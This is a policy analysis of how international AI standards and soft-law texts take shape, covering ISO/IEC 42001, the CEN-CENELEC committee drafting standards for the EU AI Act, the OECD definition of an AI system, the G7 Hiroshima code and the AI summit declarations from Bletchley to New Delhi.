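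The argument works best for standards that make products compatible. A railway company gains from using the same gauge as its neighbours, so it needs little encouragement to adopt it. Roberts and Ziosi point out that most AI standards are instead meant to protect other people from harm. The company pays for compliance while others receive much of the benefit, so it usually adopts such standards only because of pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for its reputation.

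Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Indian IT company Infosys have obtained certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, but interviewees described such cases as exceptions and said that few organisations used international AI standards. They blamed weak incentives and the number of competing documents from consortia and government institutes. In some industries a dominant buyer, such as a large retailer, can make its suppliers obtain certificates, but the customers of general-purpose AI are spread across the economy.

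Certification also suits organisations better than models. Interviewees warned that a certificate for a language model could soon lose its value, whereas a company's procedures change more slowly. Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that ISO and IEC focus on management practices and well-understood problems, and leave detailed tests to faster bodies such as MLCommons and the government institutes that evaluate advanced models. MLCommons already has a formal link with SC 42, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' links with the committee were weak.

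They accept that a management standard cannot set performance limits, so their recommendation depends on the quality of the accompanying tests. A company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 faithfully and still choose an easy test, unless a customer or regulator insisted on a harder one. The EU has not relied on the international standard alone, and European standards bodies are writing their own text on the same subject for the AI Act.

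## European standards for the EU AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the Commission cites one of these standards in the Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The committee's first standard for the Act, on quality management, appeared in July 2026, 15 months after the original deadline.

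### From request to legal effect

The Commission begins the process with a formal request. Its first, in May 2023, covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. In *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), the committee's secretariat told EU governments that a new request had moved the deadline to August 2026.

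National bodies appoint the experts, who draft the standards in five working groups. When a group agrees on a draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote. A second ballot on the final text, the Formal Vote, normally follows. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and the request before deciding whether to cite it.

CEN and CENELEC have members from 34 countries, and each member must publish every approved European standard, unaltered, as a national standard. ISO's members can choose whether to do so. India chose to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024). The British body, BSI, had to publish the European quality-management standard, and announced its launch in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with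 EU AI Act launches* (2026). Only the national bodies have this duty, so companies can still ignore the standard.

Seven of the 34 countries are outside the EU: Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The UK comes closest to being a non-committing participant. Its experts help write standards for a law that does not apply in Britain. BSI must publish those standards, but no British statute gives them legal effect.

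The United States has no national body in CEN or CENELEC, so American companies take part through the national bodies of European countries where they have offices. The AI Act binds them when they sell high-risk systems in the EU, whether or not they use the standards. They therefore benefit directly from a lenient standard, and a strict one would burden them as well as their rivals.

### Who sits on the committee

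JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and its code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or employer. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list in late 2024 for *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whose involvement other users had mentioned in posts, and found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages, for a total of 143 names.

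| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the list. Almost a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms (about 13 people, or 9% of the whole list), and more than half worked for European firms. Microsoft and IBM had four representatives each, while most European companies had one.

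The count probably missed over a quarter of the experts, since the Commission put their number at more than 200. It relied on what people said about themselves online, and consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise such work. This could bias the list, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias. The list doesn't show who attended meetings, who wrote the text or whom the consultants were working for.

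A later survey of the experts' backgrounds, run by a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness in March 2025, gave a different result. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. A year earlier it had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The two results may differ because the survey counted independent experts separately, some of whom may be consultants. The Commission did not say how many people had answered.

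### How companies and civil society exert influence

National committees matter more than headcounts because they decide how each country votes. A company can join the committee of every country where it has an office. An unnamed expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions at a meeting, which gave an impression of consensus even though "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the position their national committee had agreed, but they could influence that position beforehand.

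The few national bodies that publish their membership show a similar pattern. Industry supplied more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Membership lists also overstate how many people do the work. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the drafting and at most five wrote the standards.

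An EU regulation gives civil society a formal place in the system through four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The EU funds all their standards work with annual grants, which range from €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The organisations can join the working groups and give formal opinions, but they cannot vote. In slides for CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC described the right of opinion as having "limited teeth" and pointed out that it did not have 34 experts to place in the national committees.

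These organisations have more influence during drafting. Small Business Standards leads the working group that wrote the quality-management standard, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts, but were less sure that the improvements would survive the voting.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

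In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The organization wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, require consultants to name their clients, and apply rules on balance and conflicts of interest similar to those for its own expert groups.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked how the Commission could deny responsibility for the standards' content. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016 that the Commission must subject the drafting of harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring", and in 2024 that these standards form part of EU law.

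The Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work but argued against opening it up. It said it did not know the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform records only the national body that appointed each expert. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It added that conflict-of-interest rules like those for its expert groups would exclude the AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

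In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that important issues remained and asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency and made a series of suggestions.

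The inquiry examined the conduct of the Commission, not of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, so it did not settle whether large companies dominate the committee. Without access to minutes or participants' affiliations, outsiders cannot trace a change in a draft to the company whose employee proposed it.

### How far the Commission intervened

The Commission has no vote in JTC 21, but seven of its officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the implementation of the Act. They attend plenary sessions and working groups, explain the law to the experts and warn them about problems that could prevent a standard from being cited. The Commission says they do not take part in drafting.

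In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards at once. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. Their checklist covered, among other things, whether each text was clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests.

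The Commission says its role is to check that standards match the law, and that it cannot interfere with their technical content. In practice, legal and technical review are hard to separate, because questions such as whether a test is precise enough or what "risk" means are both legal and technical. The most consequential example is the Commission's decision that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the standard for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality-management system.

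### Two standards on similar ground

An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the American side, and large technology companies in particular, pressed hard for the international standard to fill this role. Other experts thought it fitted European law poorly. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, explained that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act concerns products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the subject line by line, following the international text where possible and departing from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

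The two standards are useful to compare because some of the same people worked on both under different mandates. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, one Microsoft employee edited the international standard and then the European one. SC 42 could write whatever its members agreed on, while JTC 21 had to meet the Commission's request.

The European text compared here is prEN 18286, the October 2025 draft, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The final standard may differ.

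| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | European draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to whom? | To the organisation (6.1.2), with a separate assessment of effects on people and society (8.4) | To people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and to property and the environment (3.4.3, 3.4.5) |
| What is the aim? | To meet the organisation's own AI policy and objectives | To meet the legal requirements, including the AI Act's (3.1.19) |
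| What evidence? | Records of risk assessments and reasons for the choice of controls | Objective evidence that requirements are fulfilled (3.1.28) and a documented strategy for complying with the law (4.4.1) |
| What can be left out? | Listed controls, if the organisation justifies this | No legal requirement that applies, though the provider chooses how to meet it (4.4.3) |
| Which systems? | Those the organisation chooses | Those the provider chooses, taking account of the law and each system's purpose (4.3) |

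ISO's common text for management standards defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. The European draft defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Its notes on severity refer to how many people are affected, whether they are under 18 and whether the damage can be undone.

The difference would matter to the two companies in the earlier example, which sell software that ranks job applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company can treat discrimination against women mainly as a source of lawsuits and weigh it against the profit from an early release. Under the European draft, interference with applicants' rights is itself the harm, and profit is not part of the calculation.

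ISO/IEC 42001 does address effects on people, although the Commission objected that the standard's concept of risk does not centre on the people whom the Act protects. NIST, the American standards agency, lists the standard's clause on impact assessment separately from its clauses on risk when comparing it with NIST's own AI framework.

The European draft ties evidence to legal requirements but is less demanding about where the evidence comes from. It lists possible ways for a provider to verify that it has controlled risks to fundamental rights: consulting the people affected, testing the system in real conditions, or asking independent experts or rights bodies to review it. An annex on consultation is only "informative", so a provider can follow the standard without following the annex.

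The biggest difference between ISO/IEC 42001 and the European draft is what a company may omit. An organisation applying ISO/IEC 42001 can leave out a listed control if it explains why. A provider using the European draft must meet every applicable requirement on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it can do so through harmonised standards, other standards or its own technical solutions.

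Neither text specifies whether the recruitment companies should shortlist women at 95% or 80% of the rate for men. Under the European draft, a provider sets its own quality objectives, which must be measurable and serve the legal requirements. More specific limits would have to come from the standards on bias and accuracy.

The European draft also borrows heavily from ISO. Its definitions of "audit", "policy" and "corrective action" come from ISO's common text for management standards, and "hazard" comes from a joint ISO/IEC safety guide. The committee mainly changed the definitions of "risk" and "quality", which in ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations.

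The comparison suggests that a precise mandate can limit the influence of companies that would prefer a lighter text. The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 did not get it, even though they had experienced staff on the committee. But JTC 21 also had more civil society participants than SC 42, and its experts had the Act's wording to work from. The account of American lobbying rests mainly on one unnamed expert, whereas the Commission's documents confirm why it rejected the international standard.

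SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, shows that CEN and CENELEC adopted the international standard as a European standard in 2026. A company can use it alongside other standards, but following it does not give the company a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act.

### The speed-up of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the committee had missed its first deadline and was unlikely to meet the second. Its secretariat blamed the technical complexity, the time needed for consensus and the many experts who were new to standards work.

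On 30 September the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, they adopted the exceptional measures described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. If the vote at the public enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without the Formal Vote.

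ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that some experts in the working groups were concerned. The chair responded with an implementation plan that took their concerns into account.

The change raised at least two concerns. A group of experts who are already active favours organisations that have the resources to be active, and the other experts see the text only when it is nearly complete. The change could be smaller than it seems if, as the national officer estimated, only a handful of people write the standards anyway.

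Skipping the Formal Vote has a clearer drawback, because any comments from the public enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard. A national body that wanted one clause changed could vote against the entire draft or accept it and hope for a revision. Until that revision, whoever got their preferred wording into the first version would keep it, and the standard could already be giving companies a presumption of conformity.

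CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and said they had consulted the four civil society and small-business organisations. The public enquiry stayed open to everyone. The two bodies also had a practical argument, because the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, and without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply.

The quality-management standard does not seem to have used the shortcut. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. CEN's catalogue lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June.

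### Where the standards stood in December 2026

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the quality-management standard on 30 July 2026 and described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as still to come. The table gives the stages that CEN-CENELEC and ETUC's newsletter reported.

| Subject | Reported stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published in July 2026 |
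| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Public enquiry expected soon, late 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | With the Commission for preview before public enquiry, November 2025 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Drafting under a newly approved scope, November 2025 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Drafting under a newly approved scope, November 2025 |
| Datasets; bias | Working drafts expected in December 2025 |
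| Computer vision | Committee draft expected in November 2025 |

The target for all the standards was the last quarter of 2026, so by early December the committee had only weeks left. The quality-management draft took its definitions of risk, harm and severity from the risk-management draft, which was less advanced. The order of publication creates a difficulty for companies, because they can set up the required management system before they have a European standard for the risk assessments that system is supposed to organise.

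A published standard creates a presumption of conformity with the Act only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists EN 18286 as in force from 14 October 2026. But in February 2026 the Commission had not cited any standard for the Act, and in July CEN-CENELEC announced only that EN 18286 had been published.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The secretariat expected the first standards in the second half of 2026, so under the old timetable many would have arrived after the duties they were meant to explain took effect.

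The new dates weaken the case for the shortcuts. If the committee finishes its drafts in early 2027, it will have time to hold the Formal Vote and deal with comments before the first duties apply. Companies will also have longer to adapt. But people such as job applicants will wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's protection against high-risk systems.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 to keep the work at ISO and IEC. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 did delay the quality-management standard by more than a year, which accounts for most of its overrun past the original deadline. But a company that sincerely preferred one worldwide standard would have made the same arguments, and the secretariat's explanations for the delay are also plausible. Whatever its motive, a participant that failed to weaken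 the standard could still benefit from the delay.

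## The OECD AI Principles and the G7 code of conduct

The OECD's Recommendation on AI is not legally binding, but the EU AI Act's definition of an "AI system" follows it almost word for word. Companies whose products fall outside that definition have no duties under the Act. The OECD is a policy organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. Sixteen of them, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, are outside the EU, and their governments helped write a definition used in a law they do not have to apply.

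### What an OECD Recommendation requires

OECD Decisions bind every member that does not abstain, but Recommendations are not legally binding. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes Recommendations as a political commitment, and the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to implement them. Under the OECD's founding convention, members adopt both Decisions and Recommendations by mutual agreement, so any member could have blocked the AI Recommendation.

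Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to the AI Principles. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine had done so by December 2023, and Hoxtell later counted ten non-members and the EU as adherents. They accepted a text they had no vote on, which is the reverse of a non-committing participant's position.

A government that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI agrees to promote five principles and follow five policy recommendations. The principles concern inclusive growth, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety and accountability. The OECD cannot inspect or penalise a government that ignores them. It asks governments twice a year to report their AI policies, and it must review the Recommendation within five years of each revision.

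### The 2019 text and its revision

The OECD's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group. The group, more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft and approved it in March, and ministers adopted the Principles on 22 May 2019. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the European Commission backed them. A month after the adoption, G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's.

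The Trump administration also supported the text, although in February 2019 it had told federal agencies to look for ways to reduce barriers to AI. Under the Recommendation, governments should encourage innovation and competition, and test new systems in controlled environments. It requires no new law, and most of its duties are qualified by phrases such as "appropriate to the context". A government that wanted little regulation could therefore comply, and so could the Commission, which was preparing a statute. These features made the text easy for Washington to accept, but they do not prove what persuaded American officials.

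The OECD revised the Recommendation in May 2024 after reviewing its first five years. The revision added material on misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, but no limits or deadlines. The new version also recommends mechanisms for people to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

The OECD's (2024) review found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy. But some governments had trouble turning such general principles into practical measures, and several thought that advanced AI would also need regulation. The evidence for the Principles' usefulness is thin in places, since only 17 governments or regions answered the question about AI's main opportunities and only seven answered the one about its risks.

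### Three definitions

The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The table compares the new definition with the Commission's proposal, as reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), and with the Act's final Article 3(1), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 12*.

| Element | Commission, 2021 | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
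|---|---|---|---|
| Type of product | Software | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Method | Any technique on an attached list | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same as the OECD |
| Objectives | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Outputs | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same four | The same four |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Designed to operate with varying levels |
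| Adapting after deployment | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Possible but not required |

The list of techniques made the Commission's version very broad. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021) notes that the list included machine learning, logic-based approaches and statistical methods. The Commission could also have amended the list without passing a new law. Boone's *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues for a definition that can be changed only through the EU's legislative process. The final Act meets that condition because it copies the OECD's wording instead of referring to the OECD's text. If the OECD revises its definition again, the Act will stay the same until EU legislators amend it.

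The OECD observes in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy, whereas the EU AI Act makes autonomy part of its test for what counts as an AI system. *Recital 12* of the Act explains that a system needs some independence from human involvement. It also excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", an exclusion absent from the OECD's definition.

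Five examples show the practical difference:

| System | Commission, 2021 | OECD, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that calculates an average | Probably covered | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| Benefits calculator that applies rules written by officials | Probably covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Medical program that reasons from encoded expert knowledge | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
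| Recruitment software trained on past hiring decisions | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chatbot that writes text | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The OECD's text leaves the first two unclear because it does not define "infers". Recital 12 narrows the word by stating that inference goes beyond basic data processing.

The benefits calculator is the clearest example of lost protection. A mistake in its rules could wrongly cut payments to thousands of people, yet the Act would not apply, however serious the harm. Other laws, such as those on data protection and administrative decisions, would still apply. The excluded systems are also easier to check, because an official can read the rules.

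The definition limits which systems the Act can cover, but a company's duties under the Act depend on the Act's own categories. Strict duties apply to the recruitment software because EU legislators put such systems on the high-risk list, and the OECD had no part in that choice.

### Who wanted a narrower definition

In October 2022 the US government sent *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) to the European Commission and selected officials in EU capitals. The paper objected that the draft AI Act still covered "hand-crafted rules-based systems". It asked for a narrower definition of AI and praised one from American federal regulations for capturing the spirit of the OECD's. A month later, AmCham EU's *AI Act updated position* (2022) similarly asked the Commission, on behalf of American companies in Europe, to align its definition with the OECD's.

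By then EU governments had been making the same case for a year. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a set of comments on the Commission's proposal, Denmark complained that the proposal's definition of AI covered statistical systems that had existed for decades. It pointed out that the OECD's definition mentioned autonomy, and wanted a recital to exclude systems that only apply codified rules. The final recital contains almost the same exclusion.

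Ireland also feared that the definition would cover ordinary automated processes. In comments the Council collected from 17 governments, Sweden also cited the OECD and asked for a narrower scope, partly because the proposal would affect simple information systems used by the police. Spain suggested replacing "software" with "machine-based system", the OECD's term, so that the Act could cover future kinds of hardware.

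The Commission itself moved toward a narrower scope. According to AlgorithmWatch's *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope*, Commission staff told public-sector operators that the proposal covered only systems whose rules humans did not influence. This seemed to contradict the draft, which listed logic-based techniques. By the time the American paper arrived, the Czech government, then chairing the Council's negotiations, had already proposed a narrower definition, according to EURACTIV's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* (2022).

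In the European Parliament, several political groups and industry organisations asked for alignment with the OECD, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* reports. By contrast, the think tank CEPS argued that a broad definition was key to the Act's success, and that the AI Office could adapt the rules to particular sectors.

The American request therefore fails one of the main tests of influence, because the states that would be bound had already asked for the same change. The United States may have strengthened their case, but it did not get the wording it recommended. The American regulations included any system "designed to think or act like a human", and the Act has no similar provision.

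### Where the words came from

The OECD's influence is easier to establish. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), sent to governments that January, states that negotiators changed the definition of an AI system to align it more closely with the work of international organisations, "notably the OECD". The OECD had adopted its new definition on 8 November 2023, a month before the final round of talks on the Act.

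But the OECD's text resembled earlier EU drafts. In *Defining AI Systems* (2023), Karathanasis compares it with the position the Parliament adopted in June 2023, which replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" and "real" environments with "physical" ones. The OECD made both changes five months later. Its text also uses "infers", as the Council's position of December 2022 did, and includes "content" among the outputs, as the Commission's proposal did.

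Only one major element of the OECD's 2023 definition, the phrase about adapting after deployment, was missing from all three EU versions. Some of the shared vocabulary goes back to the OECD's 2019 definition, which also referred to inference and autonomy. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind the revised wording, said the changes were made to reflect the scientific consensus on objectives and to cover generative AI. The OECD also wanted to align its text with other international processes.

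EU legislators and the OECD evidently borrowed from each other, which is unsurprising because 22 of the OECD's 38 members are EU states and the EU takes part in its work. The other members had a veto at the OECD but not over EU legislation. They may have influenced the wording in meetings, but the records do not show individual positions, and the main phrases had already appeared in Europe.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) argued in *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence* that the new definition was worse, because the words "human-defined objectives" made clear that people were responsible for what AI did, and dropping them invited science-fiction ideas about machines with goals of their own. The opposing argument is that the old wording gave providers room to claim that the law did not apply when a system learned an objective nobody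 had written down. For example, a video service's recommendation system may learn to keep people watching late at night. Companies remain responsible under the new wording, because the Act places its duties on those who provide and use a system.

Floridi also set out the American definitions. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 uses almost the same words as the OECD's 2019 definition, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 repeated them. Neither mentions "content". The United States helped the OECD update its definition in November 2023 while its own statute kept the older wording. The statute mainly organises federal AI research and policy, so the difference had few consequences for companies.

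The Council of Europe's treaty also uses the revised OECD definition. Its negotiators finished their text in March 2024, a few days after EU legislators finished the AI Act, according to *Regulating AI from Europe* (2025). The United States took part in both the OECD and the Council of Europe negotiations. It could accept the definition without worrying about the effect on American companies, because the treaty's scope clause lets each state decide whether to apply the full rules to companies.

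These cases show that a non-binding text can set the scope of binding law when legislators choose to copy it. EU legislators copied the OECD's wording because it suited a change they already wanted, and they added an exclusion of their own. A non-committing participant would have more influence over a law that referred to the OECD's definition and followed every revision, because any member could then block an update.

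### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 is a group of seven large democracies, and the EU also attends its meetings. Under Japan's presidency, it began the Hiroshima process on generative AI in May 2023, and that October it published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code is based on the OECD Principles and lists eleven actions, including testing systems for risks before release, reporting their limitations publicly, protecting them from theft and, where feasible, marking AI-generated content.

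All seven governments endorsed the code, but only four had a binding AI law in prospect. The AI Act would apply to France, Germany and Italy, and Canada's parliament was considering an AI bill, which lapsed in January 2025. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the code as part of its effort to promote trustworthy AI internationally. The code would soon matter less than the Act for developers selling in Europe. It added more in the United States, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, where no comparable statute applied.

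In the October text, the governments promised to propose tools for monitoring whether companies followed the code, to be developed with the OECD and others. They did not say who would do the monitoring, whether companies had to sign or what would happen to those that broke their commitments. The text does not record any government's position on these points, so it does not show who resisted stronger checks.

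In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework for monitoring the G7 code, through which companies voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they apply it. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. This is lighter monitoring than in the EU, whose code requires signatories to send the AI Office reports on their models. The Office can also use its powers under the AI Act to investigate.

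Thirteen companies promised to take part in the first round. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). The large Japanese share probably reflects Tokyo's sponsorship of the process. Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers were absent. Meta also refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only part of it, so the two schemes had some of the same gaps.

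The reports cover seven subjects, including risk evaluation, information security, incident management, content authentication and safety research. Companies describe their own practices, mostly in prose. Two developers can both report that they test models for dangerous capabilities even if one spends a week on it and the other three months, and a reader may be unable to tell the difference. The answers are more useful for comparing policies, such as whether a company has a procedure for handling incidents. Journalists, customers and regulators can also check the answers later against a company's conduct.

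### Do soft texts prepare the ground for law?

Defenders of voluntary texts argue that such texts give later legislators a common vocabulary and let governments and companies practise before rules become binding. One of Hoxtell's interviewees made this case for non-binding AI initiatives, seeing them as a foundation for regulation at other levels. Hoxtell accepts that these initiatives carry some normative weight even though they have no means of enforcement.

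The evidence for a shared vocabulary is strong. The OECD's definition of AI appears in the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, and an earlier version appears in American law. According to the OECD's review, NIST used the OECD's system for classifying AI, and Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the Principles in their national strategies. Similar wording across countries saves companies time and legal costs when they have to decide whether a product counts as AI. It also left negotiators one less point to argue over, which mattered in Strasbourg, where the scope of the treaty was already contentious.

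There is less evidence that voluntary texts lead companies to form new habits. Several of the companies that volunteered to report under the Hiroshima framework already published safety policies, so their participation does not show that the code changed what they did. Better evidence would be a company adopting its first incident procedure after reading the questionnaire, but self-reports are poorly suited to showing this.

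Soft law can also delay binding law if governments cite a voluntary code as a reason not to legislate. The EU instead supported the Hiroshima code while finishing the AI Act, and used the Act to give its own code legal consequences. The other G7 governments had made no such arrangement when they endorsed the Hiroshima code, so its effect in their countries depended on whether companies chose to follow it.

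## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Between 2023 and 2026, governments ended four international summits on AI with declarations that imposed no legal duties. At the first, at Bletchley Park in Britain, they warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The text they endorsed in New Delhi just over two years later does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed both declarations but refused to endorse the one from Paris in 2025, after the American government had tried to change its wording.

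### Four declarations compared

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, as well as the EU. These governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and systems that escape human control. They said developers of unusually powerful AI had "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including for testing it.

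The governments used the verb "resolve" four times, but only for cooperation, research and dialogue. None promised to test a model or to make a company do so, and each could fit its policies to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Ten of the countries, the EU and ten companies also backed a separate statement on bringing governments and developers together, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), but China did not.

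Governments made a more specific promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, they agreed to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. No other summit text came as close to setting the kind of limit that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves each company to set for itself. The promise was in a statement by ministers. The separate leaders' declaration had only 11 signatories including the EU, most of them Western, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

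| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation | Severe risks from frontier models | Risks to information integrity; market concentration | None, only "potential security aspects" |
| Testing | Developers are responsible for it; governments will work on tools | Governments will identify risk thresholds | Nothing new | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
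| Typical verbs | "Resolve", "affirm" | "Identify", "define" | "Recognize", "note", "commend" | "Recognize", "take note" |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU (leaders' declaration) | 57 countries, plus international and private organisations | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund |

The number of countries endorsing the summit declarations tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the content became thinner. This may reflect both a trade-off between depth and breadth and the change in whom the hosts invited. CSIS reports that the British summit was limited to 100 people from 30 countries, most of them with advanced AI industries, whereas the French one had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. It is not known whether 87 governments would have accepted the Bletchley text.

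### How the Paris text shrank

The Paris organisers started with a more ambitious text than the final declaration. Hersey (2024), in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*, described a draft that sought an international consensus on AI governance and envisaged a new global forum, with contributions from the OECD and the network of government AI safety institutes. An early draft promised "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. Hersey (2025), in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, found that the final text only "notes" those commitments and leaves out the institutes.

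The organisers had made both changes by 30 January 2025, the date of the draft that Transformer published in full. That draft is nearly identical to the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), released on 11 February, so any concession on monitoring must have come before the draft. President Trump had taken office only on 20 January, and no published account identifies who wanted the monitoring promise removed.

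The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that the Commission presented drafts of the statement to EU governments on 14, 21 and 31 January and that the final version reflected their feedback. Some of the changes therefore came from governments that went on to sign. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the drafters had again lowered their ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance.

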